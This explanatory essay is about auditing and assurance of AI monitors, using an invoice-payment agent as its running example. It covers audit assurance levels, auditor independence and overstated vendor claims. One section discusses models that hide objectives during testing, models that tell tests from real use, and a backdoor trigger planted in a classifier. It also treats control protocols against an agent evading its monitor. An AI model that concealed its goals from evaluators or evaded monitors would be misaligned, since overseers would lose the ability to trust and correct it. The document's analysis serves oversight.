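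Suppose the monitor's vendor has a Type II report for January to June. The report may show that engineers needed a colleague's approval to change the classifier's threshold and always got it. It wouldn't normally give a miss rate, and the approved threshold could be a bad one. It also wouldn't cover the invoice company's own connections to the bank. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a legal commentary, advises readers to ask whether the report covers or excludes the systems they depend on, and what has changed since the testing. If the monitor sends payment data to another company's language model, the report may not cover that company at all.

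### Four levels for frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that build the most capable models. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. In the table, grey-box access means partial access to a system's internals, and white-box access means full access.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
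|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks; can query several versions of one system and see some internal information | Most of what the company says | Achievable | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | The samples are typical, and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
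| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Nobody has a wholly new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

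The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It acknowledges that an AAL-1 engagement wouldn't count as an audit under some other fields' standards. Audits at the two lower levels can find mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud. AAL-4 is meant for situations in which each party assumes the other will cheat, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

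The paper's costs and dates are loose estimates. Some of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they stand to gain from demand for such work. Still, the paper is unusually explicit about what an auditor at each level would fail to detect, and a monitor's auditor could copy that part directly.

Brundage and colleagues also describe four ways in which an auditor can be right about the part examined and wrong about the whole, and all of them can occur with a monitor:

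- The auditor examines the vendor's newest release, but the invoice company still runs last year's.
- Someone changes a setting after the audit, such as the classifier's threshold.
- Each part works alone but they fail together. The classifier is accurate when it receives seven days of payments, for example, but the database it reads from keeps only three.
- The company protects one entrance and neglects another. The gateway is secure, but anyone with a vendor's password can send it a software update.

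Other parts of the scheme apply less well to a payment monitor. Much of the work at higher levels goes into tracking a developer's computing power so that it can't train a model in secret, and a payment monitor has no equivalent. The prices are also far too high for an accounts department. However, some strong evidence is much easier to get for a monitor. An auditor of a frontier developer may need years of access before ruling out a large undisclosed training run, whereas an auditor of the invoice company can find undisclosed payments from a known account by asking the bank for a list.

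A single level of assurance for the whole audit could therefore mislead. The auditor might have excellent evidence that the agent's payments reached the monitor, take the vendor's word for the miss rate, and have no outside evidence about supplier lookups. She would do better to report a level for each premise of the assurance case.

### How access changes the conclusion

Suppose the invoice company first gives its auditor an exported log, then a test copy of the monitor, and finally access to the source code and live systems, with permission to interview staff. She can support a stronger conclusion with each step.

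| Access | What she could write about March | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Exported log | The log shows approval for 294 of 300 payments above 10,000 euros | The log may lack payments, or contain false approvals |
| Log and test copy | The test copy caught all 300 of our planted splits, which supports a miss rate of at most 1% for splits like these | The live monitor may use another threshold, and real splits may be harder to spot |
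| Code, live systems and interviews | The live monitor matches the one we tested, but the agent has a second connection to the bank | There may be a third connection that no record lists and nobody mentioned |

An audit of only the exported log doesn't meet even AAL-1, which includes testing the system. The auditor can look for payments that break the two precise rules, but she can't give a miss rate for splitting, because the log doesn't show which permitted payments were splits.

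Test access resembles AAL-1. The auditor should write her own splits and keep them from the vendor until the test is over. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments in which the audited company can't watch or influence the tests, because a vendor that saw this year's splits could tune its classifier to catch them next year. At AAL-2, auditors also confirm that the system they tested is the one in use. For the invoice monitor, the auditor could compare fingerprints, or run the same 50 harmless payments through the test copy and the live system and check the scores match.

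She has roughly AAL-2 access through the code, live systems and interviews, and nearer AAL-3 for the code itself. Interviews can reveal actions that leave no record. She might ask an engineer and an accounts clerk separately what happens when a supplier needs money within the hour. If the clerk mentions the urgent connection and the engineer doesn't, she would examine that connection next.

The bank's payment list doesn't fit neatly into this sequence because the vendor doesn't control it. An auditor with only the exported log and the bank's list would find the 400 urgent payments, but one who had read every line of the monitor's code might miss them. A company that can afford only a small audit should ask for the bank's list before it pays anyone to read code.

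A refusal to give access is also an audit finding. When a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, meaning that they assume the missing evidence would have been unfavourable. This is harsher than marking a claim undecidable, but it is reasonable because an operator that won't let its bank send the auditor a list of payments has chosen to withhold evidence, whereas a server crash can destroy records by accident.

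### A method for examining people and processes

Kim and colleagues developed an assurance method in which interviews are central. They require an assurance method to examine both the process and its results, cover everyone involved from the system's design to its use, give assessors clear instructions, produce concrete recommendations, and have evidence that it is usable and effective.

Their prototype has four parts: a matrix showing who should be responsible for what at each stage of the system's life, an interview guide for checking whether each person did their part, a scoring guide for comparing the process and its results with good practice, and a template for the final report. An assessor applying the method to the invoice monitor would interview the head of accounts payable and the staff who read alerts, as well as the engineers. The stakeholders also include the people a system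 affects, which here would mean suppliers whose legitimate payments the monitor had held.

The researchers interviewed six experts and tried the method on two working systems, a private firm's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They report early evidence that the method is comprehensive, is usable in different organisations and can identify problems specific to a system. The tests also showed that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

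This evidence is encouraging but limited. The team that designed the method also ran both trials, and the experts who gave their opinions of it had less experience using it. The study also doesn't test whether good processes cause good results. An accounts department could have clear responsibilities and well-kept minutes but still use a classifier that misses half the splits.

The study's definition of "third-party" is also loose. It requires people from outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system. Read literally, that includes a colleague from another department, whose report a bank or insurer would probably not accept as external.

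### The Delve allegations

A separate company isn't necessarily independent either, as the dispute about Delve illustrates. Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other security certificates. Sherry reports in *The Delve Scandal*, written for the business magazine Inc., that on 18 March 2026 an anonymous account on the publishing site Substack accused Delve of producing fraudulent audit reports.

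DeepDelver (2026) writes in *Delve* as an employee of one of Delve's clients who investigated with people from other clients after a spreadsheet of audit reports leaked. DeepDelver alleges that Delve gave clients ready-made evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and that it drafted the auditors' conclusions, which audit firms signed without checking. *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (Blasting News, 2026), an Italian news report, describes the allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical apart from the client's name, logo and signature.

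Delve denies wrongdoing. Its founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, as The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported. Delve also says it doesn't issue compliance certificates, but supplies templates and passes clients' data to accredited independent auditors that the clients choose.

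Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways". That is a business decision and doesn't establish fraud. The accusations remain allegations, since The Tech's article of 9 April mentions no criminal charge, court judgment or official finding, and Mondaq's commentary describes the matter as still unfolding.

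Similar wording wouldn't prove that nobody did the work, because companies that use the same software and templates will have similar controls, and an honest auditor would describe them in similar words. But the samples, dates and exceptions should differ. Suppose a monitor vendor shows a buyer reports on 50 customers, none with an exception. If a proper audit finds an exception at one customer in ten, the chance of 50 clean reports is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The buyer should then ask the auditor which payments it tested at three of those customers.

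A low price can be another warning. DeepDelver says that Delve first asked for $15,000, then came down to $6,000 and added a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a company's systems. If that is accurate, the buyer would have paid at most $30 an hour for the testers' time, even if everything else was free. A new company may sell at a loss to win customers, but a buyer could reasonably ask to see the testers' report.

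DeepDelver also cites the AICPA's independence rules, which matter whether or not the allegations are true. Auditors must be independent in fact and in appearance, and mustn't take on the responsibilities of the company's management. They have to design their own tests and reach their own conclusions. Monitor vendors could easily take over some of this work, because a monitor that keeps the log can also generate an "audit-ready" report from it. It's fine for the vendor to supply the log and explain its format, but if the vendor also picks the payments to examine and drafts the findings, the auditor's signature adds very little assurance.

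### Pay, time and the right to publish

An evaluator can do all the work itself and still depend on the company it evaluates. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes this problem in autumn 2026, when AI companies were expanding their use of outside evaluators.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. It narrowed its assessment to fit that time but got only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Four days is much shorter than the few weeks that Brundage and colleagues expect an AAL-1 audit to take. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

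Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. But it disclosed that this free use and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a building with some AI company staff, and some people on the project the disclosure covered had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR deserves credit for publishing these ties, since readers can take them into account.

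Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, for the field's first embedded evaluation partnership. Accenture is to have much better access, similar to an employee's. However, Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. The two companies' press releases didn't mention the possible conflict of interest, and Anthropic didn't respond to NPR's request for comment.

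Some ties are hard to avoid because the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, the safety engineer who co-wrote *Assurance 2.0*, points out that people with the necessary expertise have probably met through work. A rule against all past connections might leave nobody able to do the audit, so disclosure and a waiting period between jobs are more practical. Brundage and colleagues recommend both, along with standard contract terms that would stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, they also require the funding to come from someone other than the audited company.

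Control over publication is a separate problem. Some evaluators post their full reports on their own websites, but readers often see only a short mention in the system card, the document a company issues with a new model. No common standard determines what a report must include. Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can ask for redactions. Brundage and colleagues propose letting companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and sending the full report to the board even if the public sees a shortened version.

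Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and wants laws that require outside evaluation and set its scope. The invoice company is in a better position because it can settle the terms before it buys the monitor. Its contract could give the auditor 20 working days, direct access to the bank's list, and payment on a fixed date whatever she finds. It could also limit redactions to personal data, bank details and the classifier's threshold, and let her say publicly that she had withdrawn.

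The contract also has to specify who hires the auditor. A vendor that commissions an audit to show customers wants a clean report. An operator that commissions an audit of the vendor's monitor wants to find the splits the monitor missed, because the operator bears the loss. But if the operator needs the report to satisfy its insurer, it too would prefer a clean one, so the insurer should choose the auditor.

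### Licensed verifiers

Fathom, a nonprofit led by Andrew Freedman, wants governments to license the organisations that check AI developers. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a similar proposal in 2023. According to Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the government would set outcome-based safety standards and license private verifiers to check whether developers meet them. Developers could choose to take part, and those certified by a verifier would be partly protected from liability. A verifier that failed to enforce the standards could lose its licence. In Hadfield and Clark's version, verifiers could also impose penalties on developers.

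Supporters argue that this would separate technical questions from political ones. Elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists would measure whether a system meets that limit. Competition should also push verifiers to develop better tests, which a single government agency might have less reason to do.

Scholl, an AI policy researcher, objects that verifiers would compete to please the companies that pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency wouldn't give a package the top rating, the bank could go to another that would. Government certification of the agencies didn't help, because a strict agency lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened any agency's survival. Scholl expects licensed verifiers to behave the same way,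 doing the minimum that the government requires as quickly and cheaply as possible.

One remedy is for someone else to assign the verifier, as California's report of November 2026 suggests the state might do. Scholl argues that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. That would be a real but limited loss, since a state could still give more work to verifiers that found more faults. Brundage and colleagues propose a different check, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which could revoke a verifier's accreditation. To use that power well, it would need a way to detect a failing verifier before harm occurred.

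A supervising body could find out within weeks whether a payment monitor's certificate was wrong. If a verifier has certified a miss rate of at most 1%, the body can plant 60 new splits of the kind the certificate covers. If the certificate is right and the tests are independent, the chance that six or more get through is at most about 3 in 100,000. A verifier whose monitor missed six would have to explain the result that month. The same test is much harder to run on a claim that a frontier model won't help anyone cause a catastrophe, so Scholl's comparison with the rating agencies is strongest for the developers he was writing about.

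## Where claims go further than the tests

A supervising body can plant 60 splits to check a certificate only because the certificate states a miss rate. It couldn't check a claim of "complete protection against invoice fraud" this way, because the claim gives no rate, period or list of payments. Usually the problem is less obvious. The vendor has run a real test but publishes a claim that also depends on an assumption the test didn't examine.

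### Six faulty steps

The claims in this table are invented, but monitor vendors make similar ones.

| Step from evidence to claim | Typical claim | Missing premise | Wording the evidence would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breach found, so no breach occurred | "No split payment went out in March" | Every payment reached the monitor, and the monitor flags every split | "We found no splits among the payments the monitor permitted in March. It didn't check 400 urgent payments." |
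| The record is signed, so it is true | "Cryptographic proof of everything your agent did" | The monitor recorded every action, and every entry was correct when written | "The March entries match the checkpoint that our accounting firm countersigned" |
| A component passed, so the deployment works | "Your payments are 99% protected" | The other parts work too, and the company connects them as in the test | "The classifier caught 300 of 300 planted splits on our test server. We haven't tested your bank connection." |
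| It passed then, so it works now | "Catches 99% of splits" | Nothing that affects the result has changed | "Version 4 caught 300 of 300 planted splits in January 2026" |
| It produces records, so the company complies with the law | "Makes you compliant with the EU AI Act" | The Act applies, it requires these records, and the company meets its other duties | "Records each decision and rule version, which your lawyers can compare with Article 12" |
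| Someone can check it, so someone has | "Independently verifiable", printed beside a seal | An outsider carried out the check, and the claim passed | "An auditor with the bank's list could check this. Nobody has done so yet." |

Finding no breach is only as informative as the search was thorough. Suppose an auditor gives even odds that at least one split went out unflagged in March. She makes a quick search that would find such a split 30% of the time, and finds nothing. The probability that one went out falls only to

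(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41.

A search that would succeed 95% of the time would reduce it to about 5%. At the invoice company, even catching 300 out of 300 would be consistent with missing about two splits a month, in addition to the ten that go out through the urgent connection.

### Claims in three published designs

Some research papers also claim more than they tested, often while stating the limits correctly a few pages away. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes testing an agent before a company deploys it and issuing a signed "Trust Certificate" with the verdict. For deployed agents, the paper describes a monitor that reads from a tamper-evident store of events, and claims that this architecture "ensures that the monitor has a complete, trustworthy record of agent behavior". But a tamper-evident store only lets people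 detect later changes to its entries. The study didn't test whether every action reaches the store or whether the entries are correct when first recorded.

The paper did test a way of generating test scenarios. A language model given a structured description of an industry's rules produced scenarios covering 48.3% of 125 legal requirements, compared with 33.1% when it used the common method of inventing different kinds of user. The advantage reappeared with two other language models. Tuan and Sanyal also report that the method's lead over a plain prompt wasn't statistically significant and that its scenarios were no better at exposing planted faults. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform, and they acknowledge that one author designed both the rule descriptions and the checklist used for scoring. Even if the figures are right, an agent that passed every scenario would still be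 untested on about half of the requirements, while the certificate is supposed to require 95% coverage.

*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) extends its claims from a tested component to a whole deployment. A language model writes by scoring every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing one. EHV turns the policy into a grammar and gives every forbidden token a score of minus infinity, so the model can't choose it. If the grammar limits a cancer drug to 0.75 milligrams per square metre of the patient's body surface area, the agent can't prescribe 1.5.

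Sharma wrote a simplified model of the design in a formal language and used a program to check every state the model could reach. The model had one agent, three possible actions and a limited number of policy versions, and the program found no violations in its 324 distinct states. The abstract accurately reports that forbidden actions were unreachable "in the verified bounded operating state space". The conclusion goes further, claiming that EHV "transforms governance from a manual gate into a hardware-rooted system invariant", which means a property that holds in every state of the system. For that property to hold in a hospital, the finished software would have to match the model, the grammar would have to express the policy, and the hardware would have to resist attack.

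The paper states most of these assumptions openly. Sharma also says that a harmful action that fits the grammar would go ahead and receive a clean compliance record, and that nobody has yet measured whether EHV meets its speed target of under one millisecond. The comparison with current practice is less well supported. Sharma compares 168 million actions during a 14-day delay in updating a policy with 8,194 during EHV's longest delay of 59 seconds, and claims an improvement of five orders of magnitude. Both figures come from the same assumed rate of actions, not from observing agents, so the improvement is just 14 days divided by 59 seconds. That is about 20,500, or a little over four orders of magnitude.

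Readers can easily mistake a design that could work for one that somebody has checked. In *Governing at Machine Speed*, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) propose AGIL, a system for monitoring all of a company's use of AI, which doesn't exist yet, even as a prototype. Their "design-level validation" estimates how quickly AGIL would have responded to three real incidents. The estimates include under five minutes for an attack that stole passwords through a corrupted software package, and under a second for an agent at Meta that posted unauthorised advice. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi say plainly that AGIL hasn't been built and label every estimate as theoretical, but a vendor who copied the table into a brochure under the word "validated" would be presenting estimates as results. A more accurate heading would be "How quickly we think this design could respond". The dispute about Delve also involves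 an allegation that nobody carried out checks that the reports described.

It is easier to prevent test results from being used after the tested version has been replaced. Tuan and Sanyal's certificate would be bound to a specific version and have an expiry time, though the study tested neither feature.

An accurate record of an agent's decisions does not make a company compliant, and may show that it broke the law. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank, where an agent screened new customers for money laundering. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. They say Vietnamese law makes the bank, not the vendor, liable for a missed match.

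They nevertheless expect their platform to support "the full governance and conformity-assessment requirements" of Vietnam's AI law by September 2027. Sharma words a similar point better, saying that EHV's records help a company produce evidence of compliance but don't replace its organisational controls, legal review or conformity assessment. The invoice monitor's vendor could use almost the same wording.

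### Hidden properties

A vendor can correct any of these claims by testing more or claiming less. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that for some claims, further tests of the same kind will never be enough. Both work at Lexsi Labs. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Laws and standards increasingly require evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives, which are aims that a model pursues without revealing them.
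2. Behavioural tests, in which people give a model tasks and watch what it does, record only its outputs.
3. A model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it leaves the same record as a model that has no such objective.
4. Nobody can tell the two models apart from that record, so behavioural tests can't verify that the objective is absent.
5. Evidence from inside the model might help, but the methods are immature and outside evaluators seldom have the necessary access.

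This is the same reasoning as for the two companies with identical logs, and it is sound for a model that hides its objective perfectly. But if a model revealed its objective in one test out of 100, 300 independent tests would have a 95% chance of exposing it. Behavioural tests can therefore make a hidden objective less likely without ruling it out. How well models can hide their objectives is an empirical question. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models told tests from real use, which makes good concealment more plausible but doesn't show that it is perfect.

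They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support inferring the claim from it. A fragile claim may still be true and useful. At the invoice company, "No split payment went out in March" is fragile whether or not a payment was split.

An inventory of 21 instruments is meant to show that governments ask for more than evaluators can check. Seventeen are laws, standards and policies from 13 jurisdictions, and the other four, including a vetoed California bill, are there for comparison. An instrument is rated green if independent verifiers can routinely check what it requires, amber if they could do so with special access, and red if they lack the access they would need. Sixteen instruments are amber and three are red. Singapore's AI Verify is partly green, and one UN resolution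 has no rating. The accompanying text refers to four red rows, apparently because it counts the vetoed bill twice.

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the coding is partly normative, since it depends on what access they think a verifier should be expected to get. They checked only four rows against the original legal texts. They report that the overall finding holds under other plausible codings. However, their main definition rates an instrument green if evaluators already have the access that its accepted evidence assumes, and several instruments are rated amber even though they accept evidence that needs only behavioural access, which evaluators have. The ratings seem to depend instead on whether behavioural tests could establish the claim, which is the point in dispute. The inventory therefore only weakly supports the first step of the argument, but the reasoning about identical records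 doesn't depend on it.

As a remedy, they want laws to state what behavioural tests can establish, and to set separate standards for narrow, measurable claims and for claims that something hidden is absent. They also propose a voluntary pilot. A developer would make a claim in the form "The model reliably Φ in context C", where Φ might be refusing detailed requests for help with biological weapons, and support it with three kinds of evidence from inside the model:

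- a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal values to tell whether a prompt calls for the behaviour;
- an experiment that alters parts of the model to find which ones produce the behaviour;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

The probe would have to rank a positive case above a negative one at least 95% of the time. An outsider would reproduce the evidence inside protected hardware, using thresholds fixed beforehand, and publish the result even if the attempt failed. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller experiments are feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full set of evidence is not yet feasible on the largest models.

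Seth and Sankarapu answer three objections. The first is that better behavioural tests and safety cases would be enough, as they are in aviation. They reply that physics limits how an aircraft can fail, while frontier models have no comparable limits. The second is that the methods for looking inside models are too immature, which is why Seth and Sankarapu want the pilot to be voluntary. The third is that evaluators mainly need more access. They reply that the access evaluators get now mostly produces more behavioural evidence.

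They think the strongest objection is that evidence from inside a model could be just as fragile, since a probe may respond to something that only occurs alongside the property. They hope that agreement among three methods will guard against this, and say that if the pilot fails, governments should ask for narrower claims. That concession is more convincing than the hope, because a developer could train a model to look good on all three methods.

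The remaining objection, which matters most for monitors, is that developers could use control protocols instead of showing that a model has no hidden objectives. These protocols limit the harm a model can do whether or not it has such objectives. Seth and Sankarapu reply that this doesn't establish what laws often require. But the invoice company doesn't need to know whether its agent has a hidden objective to split invoices if only the gateway holds the bank password and the monitor catches splits.

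The argument therefore doesn't apply to most claims about the invoice monitor. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests suit narrow claims that can be broken into measurable parts. Testers can measure the miss rate on a stated kind of split, and trial payments can show whether the monitor holds a payment of 10,001 euros. The argument does apply to claims about what an unreadable component will never do. Suppose someone trained the classifier to permit any payment with one particular eight-digit reference number. The chance that 300 tests with random references include that number is about 3 in a million. Passing all 300 tests would not justify saying "the classifier has no back door", though the vendor could say who had access to the training data and have a second classifier check the same payments. The claim "our agent will never try to evade the monitor" has the same problem.

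### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a fire destroyed the Royal Air Force aircraft Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan. All 14 service personnel aboard died (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The aircraft had a safety case, which the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave severely criticised in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, according to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes Haddon-Cave calling the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. He blames a widespread assumption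 that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

That assumption extends a past record to the present. Thirty years of flying is evidence of safety, but only weak evidence about a rare combination of events. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the review found that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and caught fire on a hot pipe. Design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed, and earlier incidents should have served as a warning.

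The people working on the safety case also expected to confirm that the aircraft was safe, when their job was to look for reasons it might not be. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. Nobody can test that judgement, but the safety case was meant to find such hazards, and having an independent adviser didn't ensure that it did.

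If an invoice company's accounts department has used a monitor for five years without discovering a fraud, its staff may treat the next assurance case as paperwork. They should ask how many frauds the monitor would have caught if there had been any.

The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. In a statement that December, *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the plans for a new approach to safety cases and an independent military airworthiness authority. The government kept safety cases, so it evidently blamed the failure on how they were carried out rather than on the method itself.

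### Two cases before the Federal Trade Commission

Regulators can also act against vendors that overstate what their products do. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, announced a settlement with the software company accessiBe. The company sold a plug-in that it said could make any website comply with the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, technical criteria for making websites usable by people with disabilities. According to the complaint, as quoted by the law firm Fredrikson, accessiBe promised every business compliance within 48 hours for $490 a year, but the plug-in sometimes failed on basic elements such as menus, headings and tables. The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had made paid articles look like independent reviews.

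The FTC approved the final order on 22 April 2025 (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *FTC Settles with accessiBe for Misleading Statements About WCAG Compliance*, 2025). The order required accessiBe to pay $1 million. According to the FTC, it also bars the company from claiming without evidence that its automated products make any website compliant or keep it compliant over time. The order thus treats continued compliance as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Fredrikson reports that people had sued scores of accessiBe's customers over inaccessible websites. As with the Vietnamese bank, the customers who relied on the vendor's software still faced the legal risk.

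Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. In its complaint of April 2025, the FTC said independent testing had found the tool just 53% accurate on general-purpose content. If half of the texts tested came from AI, guessing would score 50%. The FTC alleged that the company had prepared the underlying model only for academic writing, though it sold the tool for much wider use. A monitor vendor would make the same mistake if it tested a classifier on a wholesaler's invoices and advertised the resulting accuracy figure to builders.

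The final order followed on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims aren't misleading and the company already has competent and reliable evidence for them. It must also keep that evidence and notify eligible customers about the settlement, the FTC says.

Both cases ended in settlements, so no court tested the allegations, and the orders bind only the two companies. It is unclear how much evidence the FTC would want from the vendor of a payment monitor. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards for AI performance claims are still developing, but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. A developer can also correct the record without waiting for a regulator, as Beshane did by withdrawing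 the first RuntimeGuard-AI's performance claims.

### In defence of simple claims

Vendors can reasonably object that customers won't read all this. A manager who has one afternoon to compare five monitors can't use five pages of caveats. She may just pick the cheapest or most familiar one, and price or familiarity could be a worse guide than a slightly inaccurate claim.

Strict wording may also favour vendors who disclose less. Suppose one vendor reports that its monitor caught 297 of 300 planted splits and lists the invoice formats it can't read, while a competitor advertises "bank-grade protection" and publishes no results. A critic can find fault with the first vendor's test, wording and three misses, but the competitor's claim is too vague to check. If regulators and journalists mostly pursue claims they can show to be false, vendors will learn to avoid making checkable claims.

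The first objection is easier to answer, because a short claim can state its scope:

"Version 4 caught all 300 splits that an outside auditor planted in January 2026, among payments sent through the gateway."

The manager learns from those 20 words which version passed, what the test was, who ran it, when, and which payments it covered. The wording is essentially Seth and Sankarapu's form for a claim, with the context filled in. Some claims can be even shorter. For the approval rule, "holds every payment above 10,000 euros that reaches it" is fine if a programmer has read the code and the results from the trial payments match the claim.

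Any short claim omits something, so a useful rule for the vendor is to include whatever would probably change the manager's decision. If the auditor made those 300 splits from only 20 templates, the vendor should say so, because they may count as only 20 tests. The make of the test server is unlikely to affect her decision, so it can stay in the assurance case.

Buyers can do more than critics about vendors who don't say what was tested. They can ask every vendor the same questions: which version was tested and when, how many breaches the tester planted and how many the monitor caught, what share of the bank's payments appeared in the log, and who ran the test. A vendor that advertises "bank-grade protection" then has to give figures or leave blanks where a competitor reports catching 297 of 300 planted breaches.
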